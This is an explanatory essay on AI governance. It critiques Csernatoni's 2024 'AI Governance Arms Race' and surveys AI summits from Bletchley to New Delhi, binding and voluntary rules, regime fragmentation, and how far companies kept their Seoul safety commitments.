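# Raluca Csernatoni's critique of AI summits: "The AI Governance Arms Race" (Carnegie Europe, 2024)

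## What the essay says

Raluca Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* is a short essay on the international effort to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Carnegie Europe, the Brussels office of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it on 7 October 2024. Csernatoni argues that governments, international organisations and technology companies are competing to set the rules for AI in their own interest, and that their summits often end in non-binding declarations. She wants the summits to lead to binding treaties, and each body to take a distinct role and coordinate formally with the others.

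Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe who works on European security and defence and on emerging disruptive technologies. Her essay is about 2,000 words long. She writes for people who follow international policy and mentions the G20 and BRICS+ without explaining them, but she assumes no technical knowledge of AI. She had published a longer paper, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work on the essay. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the views in the essay are Csernatoni's own.

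### The setting in October 2024

Most of the summits the title refers to belong to the AI summit series, in which governments host ministers, company executives and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. When Csernatoni was writing, France was preparing the third, which it held in Paris in February 2025. India followed in New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is next in 2027, according to Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*.

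Csernatoni's list of AI summits includes the UN's AI for Good Global Summit and the 2024 meeting in Italy of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, but she examines only the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. She wrote before the Paris summit took place, so her verdict on it is a forecast.

Many other bodies were writing rules for AI by then. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, did the same in 2021. The G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China, as Natorski records in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Southeast Asian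 and African states also produced regional documents that year.

Three major measures then followed in the ten weeks or so before the essay. The EU's AI Act came into force in August. On 5 September the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. On 22 September, at the UN's Summit of the Future, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the compact promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A UN advisory body that surveyed the field in 2024 found, in words Natorski quotes, "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles", but no global framework that was both comprehensive and representative.

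### Binding, non-binding and enforceable rules

Csernatoni's complaint about all this activity is mostly about its legal force. A binding rule creates a legal duty, while a non-binding one is a promise or recommendation that anyone can ignore without legal consequence. A rule is enforceable when some body or procedure can detect a breach and attach a consequence to it. A government can therefore have a binding duty that nobody can enforce.

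UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is backed by 193 countries but is non-binding. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is enforceable. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that an EU regulation of this kind applies to private companies as well as governments, needs no further national legislation, and contains provisions that individuals can rely on in ordinary national courts.

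The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a binding treaty, but Csernatoni finds that it lacks a robust mechanism for compliance reports and enforcement. It creates legal duties for states once they have ratified it and it is in force, but signature alone does not. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, ten parties had signed when her essay appeared and none had ratified. The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so.

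### The box of twenty initiatives

Near the start of the essay Csernatoni gives a box of examples, sorted into five groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | Csernatoni's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, norms and principles | Statements of the values that AI should respect | The UN system's own ethical principles; the OECD AI Principles; the Asilomar AI Principles; UNESCO's Recommendation; an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE |
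| Laws and binding regulations | Rules that create legal duties | The EU's AI Act; the Framework Convention; China's measures for labelling AI-generated content |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Practices that organisations undertake to follow without a law behind them | The G7's Hiroshima Process code; the White House's Voluntary AI Commitments; Microsoft's code for its generative AI services; Canada's voluntary code |
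| Frameworks and guidelines | Guidance on classifying AI systems and managing their risks | The White House executive order on AI; its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST; the OECD's classification framework |
| Standards and certifications | Technical specifications, and outside checks that a system meets them | The AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC; the IEEE P7000 series; the European bodies' work on AI standards; the Responsible AI Institute's certification programme |

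Only three of the twenty entries are listed under laws and binding regulations. This is the closest the essay comes to a statistic, but little can be concluded from it, because Csernatoni offers the entries as examples and gives no rule for choosing them. Another author could have picked twenty others and found a different share. The sorting is also loose. An executive order, which is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies, appears among the frameworks and guidelines. Some entries are finished documents, while the ISO and IEC entry is a committee.

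Even entries in the same group differ in how much anyone has promised. The G7's code contains eleven commitments, on matters such as risk management and transparency reporting, but companies have not signed up to it as they did to some national commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Microsoft's code comes from one company and concerns its own services.

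Natorski summarises a different scheme, by Michael Veale, Kira Matus and Robert Gorwa, with six categories: ethical codes and councils, industry self-governance, contracts and licensing, standards, international agreements, and domestic regulation that reaches beyond a country's borders. Csernatoni's box has no category for contracts, and it groups international agreements with domestic regulation. Grouping them hides a difference that matters to her case, because only one of her three binding examples, the Framework Convention, is a treaty among states. The other two are laws that the EU and China each wrote for their own territory, and however strict such laws are, they do not provide the international agreement she is asking for.

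Golpayegani and colleagues provide some independent support for the general picture. They used criteria set in advance to collect 13 documents on AI that supranational bodies had issued between January 2018 and August 2025. Most of these are non-binding too. They count the AI Act as the only regulatory instrument in the collection, which also includes the Framework Convention, still unratified when they wrote. Eight of the 13 documents come from EU bodies, and the collection leaves out national laws and company codes, so it can be used to check one part of Csernatoni's box at most.

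### The argument in order

Csernatoni does not number her steps, but they come in a clear sequence.

1. No binding international treaty governs AI worldwide. Csernatoni starts from this absence and traces the rest of the trouble to it.

2. Many actors have moved into the gap. International organisations, regions, technology companies and great powers such as the United States and China have each developed an approach of their own. The international frameworks are mostly voluntary, and nobody can secure compliance with them across borders. She calls the result fragmented.

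3. These actors compete with one another to set global standards that suit their national or corporate interests. This is what she means by a governance arms race, and she insists that the competition is real and the phrase more than a metaphor. It is a contest over who writes the rules, which is a different thing from the contest to build the most powerful AI.

4. Summits are a symptom of the competition. Her term for them is "summit pageantry": high-profile gatherings that often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. She suspects that hosting such events has become a fashion, and she fears that the display of diplomacy obscures the need for enforceable rules.

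5. Voluntary norms let companies pick which guidelines to follow. Her main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed at Seoul. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) The companies promised to publish their safety protocols, with no legal penalty if they fail to.

6. This risks a race to the bottom, in which the drive for technological superiority overrides ethical concerns. Without enforceable rules, governments and corporations can push the uses of AI further with too little oversight. Military applications and mass surveillance worry her most.

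7. The bodies involved should therefore divide the work. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technologies and press for binding treaties on them. The EU would promote the approach of its AI Act through other organisations, the Council of Europe would carry on with human rights and offer its convention as a model, and the UN would work on unequal access to AI. Formal mechanisms for coordination would stop these bodies from duplicating or undercutting each other's work. She does not describe the mechanisms.

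Csernatoni's argument is weakest where it links competition to pageantry. She asserts that the summits are a symptom of rivalry over the rules but does not show how the rivalry produces them. A government might host a summit for prestige, without particularly wanting to write anyone else's rules. Delegations might settle for a vague declaration because they disagree, or because the subject is new and nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like. The facts she cites about Bletchley and Seoul fit any of these explanations.

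She also holds the Bletchley and Seoul summits to a demanding standard. She writes that Bletchley did not aim at the enforceable regulation needed to pause frontier AI development, and that Seoul stopped short of a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. But she never argues for a pause, and her closing proposals don't include one. A reader who thinks a pause is unnecessary could accept the rest of the essay and still find the summits less disappointing than she does.

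Csernatoni's descriptions of the Framework Convention are hard to reconcile. She begins from the absence of a binding international treaty, then presents the convention as the first legally binding treaty on AI and calls it "legally enforceable", and a paragraph later faults it for lacking a robust enforcement mechanism. The definitions above resolve most of the difficulty. In October 2024 the convention was a treaty text that would create binding duties once it was in force. It had no ratifications and weak provision for enforcement, and it was not a worldwide treaty, so "enforceable" was the wrong word. She also makes a smaller error in her proposals by attributing the Global Digital Compact to UNESCO, when it is an annex to a UN General Assembly resolution. Neither point damages her main argument, but the first matters for her remedy, because she wants rules that are both binding and enforceable,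 and a treaty can be binding without being enforceable.

### Where she hedges

The title and closing lines are more combative than much of the essay. Early on, Csernatoni doubts whether a unified framework is achievable, given cultural divides, differing values and geopolitical competition. In the last paragraph, she says that the race to govern AI should create a unified, enforceable framework. She never returns to her doubt, so the essay ends on a goal she earlier described as possibly out of reach. Her practical proposals are more modest, and a division of labour among existing bodies could be worth having even if no single framework followed.

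Csernatoni is fairly generous to the summits. She calls Bletchley an essential step towards global norms for AI safety and credits its declaration with acknowledging the high risks of AI. She says Seoul did better than early concerns about its limited scope had suggested. She thinks summits are unusually well placed to act as a catalyst, but complains that their hosts have not used that position. She qualifies most of her criticisms with "often" or "frequently". She also writes that the Paris summit, then four months away, "could" sideline safety, because its French organisers had played it down in favour of economic growth.

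Csernatoni also grants that voluntary commitments play a crucial role in the early stages of regulating a new technology, but she objects that they are often too weak to ensure that companies comply. She does not say when the early stage ends, and the Seoul commitments were less than five months old when she wrote.

Csernatoni also considers the success of binding law uncertain. She says the AI Act may not set global norms, and that its influence will depend on how the United States and China respond. She warns that a change in US policy after the presidential election, then a month away, could undo progress on the Framework Convention.

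### Reception

The essay is a short policy commentary and seems to have received only modest attention, as is common for such pieces. Most mentions of it are in reference wikis, and no published reply appears to address it by name. Natorski, who surveyed the same field less than a year later, does not cite it. The objections to Csernatoni's argument come from people writing on the same questions without replying to her directly.

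*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is a memo with thirty authors, published shortly before the Paris summit for the officials who would decide the series' future. They judge the first two summits a success and credit regular meetings with turning early discussions into firm commitments. Like Csernatoni, they worry about a crowded field, and they want the summits to keep to the governance of the most advanced AI, which is close to the niche she has in mind. Two of the thirty, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, worked at the Carnegie Endowment.

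## Fragmentation and the race to set the rules

Csernatoni complains that AI governance is fragmented, with rules written by many bodies that have different members, aims and standards, and no common authority above them. The word "fragmented" implies criticism. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that "decentralisation" describes much the same arrangement and can sound like a virtue.

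Fragmentation can cause three kinds of problems, which need different solutions. Two bodies can overlap by doing the same work. Two rules can conflict, so that nobody can comply with both. A country can also be excluded, belonging to none of the bodies and having no say in rules that affect it anyway. Merging two bodies ends their overlap, for instance, but does not help a country that belonged to neither.

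### What the essay shows

Five entries in Csernatoni's box of examples state ethical principles for AI, which shows some overlap, though she does not compare what they say. Some of the overlap in the field comes from borrowing. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) credit the OECD's principles with a significant role in shaping policy in the EU, Japan, Canada and Latin America. Borrowing increases the number of documents but makes the rules more similar.

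Her argument that the rules conflict is much weaker. She warns of countries and companies setting conflicting principles and standards, but never names two rules that conflict.

Csernatoni's list of five summits makes the field look more crowded than it was. Three belong to the AI summit series, and the other two, the G7 and AI for Good, are regular events that predate it. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) count the G7's 2026 meeting as its 52nd and that year's AI for Good summit, organised by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), as the seventh. Csernatoni could have strengthened her list with the summits on military AI that began in 2023, since military applications are among her main worries. Those summits appear in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference,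 a China-based body.

On exclusion she says that influential players might dominate, and she wonders whether the BRICS+ group of emerging economies will have enough influence. She gives no figures, but good ones had come out eighteen days before her essay, in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
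- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Seven countries were parties to all seven initiatives, and 118 of the UN's 193 members were parties to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They included only one of the 23 countries in the Eastern European group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

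The figure of seven is less significant than it seems. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and no others could have been party to all seven initiatives because the sample includes a G7 statement. Two more countries were party to the other six, so without that statement the top group would have had nine members.

The figure of 118 excluded countries is more informative, but it depends on leaving out the UN's own instruments. Counting UNESCO's Recommendation, which has near-universal backing, would have brought it close to zero. Leaving those instruments out suited the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was arguing for new UN institutions, though it stated the exclusions openly. It also left out purely regional initiatives and did not count a country as a party just because the EU or the African Union was one. According to its draft slides, only nine of the 118 were among the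 top 60 AI nations, so most of the excluded countries had little AI development of their own to regulate. Their citizens still use AI systems that companies build elsewhere.

Exclusion is therefore the best documented of the three problems in 2024, but Csernatoni gives the least evidence for it. Admitting more countries to a body would also make it harder to agree on the strict rules she wants.

### Is a regime complex so bad?

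In her longer paper of March 2024, Csernatoni used a more neutral term for the same field, calling it a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping agreements and institutions that govern one issue without a hierarchy among them. She already found it fragmented, and she expected the EU to struggle to navigate it because the EU relies on the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU law shapes markets and legislation abroad. But she also saw an international community of experts forming around shared ideas of safe and trustworthy AI. The October essay includes neither the term nor this more hopeful observation.

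Two weeks after that paper, Klein and Patrick argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the world would probably get a regime complex whatever anyone preferred, because AI raises too many kinds of problem and involves too many actors, with too much rivalry among them, for one global body to manage. They also think the arrangement suits AI. Different bodies can work at the same time on the science, on wider access to the technology and on its military uses. A small group can move quickly on one subject while all countries discuss another. Work can also begin without treaties, which they expect to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

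Klein and Patrick accept that this has drawbacks. Because nobody directs the whole, bodies can repeat each other's work or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. A government that dislikes one body can also turn to a friendlier one or found a rival, a practice known as forum shopping. Regime complexes already exist for climate change, global health and cyberspace, and Klein and Patrick treat the last as a warning because discord among the major powers has split it so badly.

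Cihon and colleagues reviewed the history of other international regimes and found support for both sides. Their best example of real conflict comes from environmental law. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases that climate agreements were trying to reduce. It took decades to agree on an amendment. A similar example from AI would make Csernatoni's case much stronger.

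The same history shows why a single authority is hard to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body can also be fragile, since companies have only one place to lobby and the whole system fails if that body does. Cihon and colleagues think that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend that, before anyone decides to centralise, the existing bodies be monitored to see whether they contradict each other, coordinate, and move to fill gaps. Csernatoni does not attempt this in her essay.

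Chatham House, a think tank in London, goes further and recommends some splintering. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which it published during the New Delhi summit, argues that the big meetings have taken on too many participants and agendas. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people in New Delhi. The comment proposes that smaller expert or regional meetings work out solutions and large gatherings spread them later, an approach it calls "splintering to scale". This is plausible, but most of its examples are efforts still under way, such as talks on technical safety standards and on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The approach would also still need American and Chinese support, as the comment concedes.

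None of these writers denies the costs that Csernatoni describes. They disagree with her mainly about the alternative, though her proposal that each body find its own niche is close to their view, because it amounts to a tidier regime complex. The larger disagreement is about treaties. She wants summits to push for them, while Klein and Patrick expect most progress to come without them for years.

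### Three different races

Csernatoni describes AI governance as an arms race, claiming that there is a real contest to set the rules and that this contest makes the rules worse.

There is good evidence that powers are competing to set the rules. In her March 2024 paper, Csernatoni says the EU rushed to approve the AI Act partly because it feared losing its lead in digital regulation. She also recounts that the United States led an attempt to exempt private companies from the Framework Convention by default. The European Commission was reportedly preparing to push back, because it wanted the convention to match the AI Act as closely as possible. Merging bodies would not have ended this dispute, because the two powers were already competing over a single text inside one organisation.

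The claim that competition makes rules worse is harder to assess, because Csernatoni conflates three races. Some governments race to regulate first, hoping that others will copy their laws. Haste may make these laws clumsy, but it gives governments no reason to make them lax. Other governments race to avoid regulation to keep or attract companies, and this does weaken rules. The race to build the most capable AI underlies both, and gives governments and companies a motive to treat safety rules as a handicap. Csernatoni blames this last race for the race to the bottom, in which each actor loosens its rules to avoid falling behind, although her title refers to the race to govern AI.

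Competition to set rules could still weaken them in at least two ways. First, a government or organisation that wants many others to adopt its rules may weaken them to win support. Cihon and colleagues recount how climate negotiators similarly settled for few legal duties in the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Second, participants may engage in forum shopping. In the long dispute over intellectual property in trade, rich countries moved the subject from one UN agency to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. AI companies can do this too. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading firms had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

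Some direct evidence also suggests that the race to build AI puts pressure on governments to loosen their rules. By early 2024, according to Klein and Patrick, Chinese policymakers had relaxed some AI rules and their enforcement for fear of holding back industry and competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy had similar misgivings about the AI Act's rules for the large models that underlie many AI products, although the EU kept those rules. Competition can also encourage better rules. Csernatoni herself writes that foreign governments often adopt EU laws because of their high quality, and a government that wants others to copy its laws has some reason to write good ones.

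### One model in several jurisdictions

A single product release shows how the different rules meet in practice. Suppose a Californian company wants to offer a new frontier model in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. The main instruments it would face in the second half of 2026 are these:

| Instrument | Does it bind the company? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Compliance with rules for general-purpose models, and with transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 |
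| California's SB 53 | Yes | Incident reports covering four categories of risk |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days of federal access before release |
| China's generative AI and labelling measures | Yes | Controls on prohibited content, and labels on AI-generated material |
| Britain's five AI principles | Only through existing law in each sector | Safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress |
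| Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the G7 code | No | Published safety protocols, and reports on risk management |

The Framework Convention is absent because it would reach the company only through national measures.

These demands are mostly compatible. The company can report incidents in California, follow the AI Act in Europe and give the US government early access, all for the same model. A closer comparison of the legal texts might reveal conflicting definitions or deadlines, but the main requirements don't force the company to break one rule to follow another. China is the hardest case. Its rules restrict content related to the "subversion of state power", which users elsewhere may freely discuss. The company could offer a separate Chinese version or stay out of the market. Either choice has drawbacks, but each law governs the service in its own territory, so the company can still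 obey China's rules and those of other countries.

Faveri and colleagues say that such regimes do conflict, but their examples are unconvincing. They suggest that a healthcare algorithm that meets the EU's strict data rules may violate US state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data, but a company doesn't break those laws by collecting less than they allow. They also say that China's security reviews for AI exports clash with Canada's emphasis on ethical innovation, but an emphasis doesn't legally require anything of companies.

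Their argument about cost is better. Large companies can afford a separate compliance effort for every market and small ones often cannot, so differing rules protect the companies that are already ahead. They compare this with the incompatible mobile phone standards of the 1990s, which large firms could support all at once but small handset makers could not. (Google's charitable arm funded their report, though this argument is not flattering to Google.) They would allow laws to differ, on the model of the standard shipping container, which travels through countries with different speed limits because all of them can handle the same box.

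The example also shows that Csernatoni's fear of companies picking and choosing among guidelines applies only to the voluntary instruments in the table. Companies must comply with every binding instrument that covers them, so each new one adds to their obligations.

### Summer 2026: duplication or blocs?

Tanner and colleagues describe a run of meetings in June and July 2026 that looks, at first sight, like the confusing web Csernatoni predicted.

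Some of the fragmentation was duplication. Between 6 and 10 July, Geneva hosted the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the ITU's AI for Good summit, and a forum on the information society that the ITU co-organises. Unequal access to AI was a theme of the Global Dialogue, and a commission launched alongside AI for Good made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. At Évian in June, G7 leaders had agreed on commitments to protect children from AI-related harms, and three weeks later the UN Secretary-General proposed his own child safety pledge. The overlap did little obvious damage. Holding three events in one city in the same week saves small delegations some travel, and repeated attention to child safety may help. More worryingly, the leaders' texts from Évian did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process, although its reporting framework had been updated only in May.

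Other events looked more like blocs forming. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No Western country signed, and few African ones did. In Washington in June, ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. This brought the number of signatories to 24.

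This is strong evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence of a race to set rules. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration about supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which several participants doubted what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. Some saw the Chinese-led organisation as a public relations exercise with no clear commitments. Both groups seem to be competing mainly for partners, supplies and markets. After the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models, which a set of common AI rules would not provide.

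The blocs could still write conflicting rules. Participants thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Incompatible standards for agents would be the kind of conflict that Csernatoni's essay lacks. Both sides already complain about fragmentation. The World Internet Conference blames it partly on export controls and "technological blockades". It recommends a system centred on the UN, while also praising China's plan for a new organisation.

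American policy that summer gives some support to the fear of a race to the bottom. The executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's obligations the same summer. Both choices favour lighter rules, but Tanner and colleagues do not show that either government was responding to the other, so these may be separate decisions rather than a race.

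A US presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security comes closer to what Csernatoni feared. It orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Companies that want government contracts now have a reason to drop their own restrictions, possibly including those on military use. This pressure comes from the government's power as a customer and would exist even without a race to write global rules.

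## Whether the summits are only symbolic

Csernatoni calls the summits pageantry because their results are often only symbolic, but "symbolic" can mean several things. A declaration may have no legal force, or it may change no one's behavior. It may also replace action that governments would otherwise have taken, in which case the summit does harm by making it look as if someone is dealing with the problem.

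Csernatoni documents that the summits' outcomes lack legal force, but non-binding outcomes can still matter, since people keep many promises that no court would enforce. To show that the summits changed nobody's conduct, she would have to compare what companies and governments did before and after them, or compare signatories with non-signatories. To show that the summits displaced real action, she would need to identify a law or treaty that a government dropped, delayed or weakened because a summit offered something easier. Her essay contains neither kind of evidence. More evidence has become available since she wrote it, mostly about conduct.

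### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain devoted the Bletchley summit to the risks of frontier AI. Every government that took part signed a declaration warning of deliberate misuse and of systems that escape human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

Its most tangible result was a new kind of government body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, recount that Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023 and that Japan followed in February 2024. By the following autumn seven jurisdictions had such an institute or something like one. The first three had no regulatory powers, so they could not stop a company from releasing a model. But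 Britain had committed around £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, which is more than a gesture. (The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.)

The Bletchley summit was only partly responsible for the three institutes. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, seven months before the summit. Araujo and colleagues think the British process leading up to the summit heavily influenced all three institutes, which is a weaker claim than saying the summit created them.

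At the Seoul summit, governments tried to turn shared concern into specific commitments. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation in safety science, but China did not. The statement led to a network of safety institutes, and the United States arranged the network's first meeting for that November. Governments also planned to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The best-known result was the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

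Csernatoni's forecast that Paris could sideline safety was largely right. France renamed the safety summit the "AI Action Summit" and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration, but this is weaker evidence for her forecast, since a government can reject a text for reasons unrelated to safety.

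However, the Paris summit was also the deadline for the promises companies had made in Seoul, and that deadline had some effect regardless of the French programme. The official list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new names on 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit. Csernatoni did not foresee that a summit could neglect safety and still set a deadline for safety work.

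India used the New Delhi summit to promote wider access to AI and its benefits. The declaration had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. Both the United States and China endorsed it. This partly answers the complaint about exclusion, since most countries had no part in the main non-UN initiatives of 2024.

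The New Delhi Declaration covered seven broad themes, including science, economic growth and trusted systems, and pointed to voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, but contained no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. Of the four declarations, New Delhi's seems to best fit Csernatoni's idea of pageantry, which she wrote about sixteen months earlier.

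### The missing pause

Csernatoni faults the Bletchley and Seoul summits for bringing no binding pause, but neither summit aimed at one. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, describes the summits as a "high-level forum to advance discussion on AI governance". The summits may have been too timid, but the lack of a pause doesn't make them only symbolic.

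She also overlooks the closest thing to a pause that the summits have produced. The companies that signed at Seoul promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. The promise has no legal force, and each company decides for itself what is intolerable. Still, it is a good test of whether companies keep voluntary commitments when doing so becomes inconvenient.

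### What the companies promised, and who delivered

The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave companies until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework for severe risks. In it, each company had to:

- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, in terms that make it possible to check whether a model has crossed them
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
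- say what it would do if a model reached them

Companies could change their approach later if they publicly gave their reasons.

Four more companies joined the original sixteen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of who has published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies still missing:

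| Signatories | Safety framework | Some other document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Four that joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | | 01.AI, Minimax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain those. The other nine frameworks came afterwards. Companies that never signed have a worse record of publishing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published. Companies already willing to publish may have been the most likely to sign, so the comparison doesn't prove that signing made the difference. But nine new frameworks after a public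 promise with a deadline are fairly good evidence that the summit changed what some companies did.

The pledge had the least effect on Chinese companies, the group an international summit was most useful for reaching. Governments could have asked American companies for frameworks without a summit, but bringing in Chinese companies was harder, and the British government presented the global spread of signatories as a world first. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, had published a framework by December 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

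Praising the commitments did not guarantee that a company would keep them, either. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, called them "such a crucial step forward" in a UK government press release, but Inflection is one of the six signatories that have shown no evidence of keeping them.

### How good are the frameworks?

Publishing a document is only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which METR later listed as having frameworks. The group found that even the better documents set vague risk thresholds.

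Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The weighted totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

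These scores need some care. The criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to reach, and a median of 18 per cent doesn't mean that companies kept 18 per cent of their promises. The researchers also read only the frameworks, so a company with good practices and a sparse document would score badly. (Most of them worked at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third.)

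In the Seoul text, companies promised thresholds that others could check, but all twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. In METR's comparison, only eight of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting development, although every signatory had accepted that it might have to.

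The closest study of what companies do, as well as what they write, concerns an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of sixteen companies had done what it promised. The average score was 54 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 per cent and Apple at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

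A score of zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Some of the companies hardly develop models. So the true rate of compliance may be higher than 54 per cent, but nobody outside the companies can tell. The researchers also could not establish whether companies behaved differently because of their promises. They warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of action, which is close to Csernatoni's worry about symbolic gestures.

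### The retreat from promises to pause

By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when their models approached danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Some now make their decisions depend on what competitors do. The institute had asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to early June.

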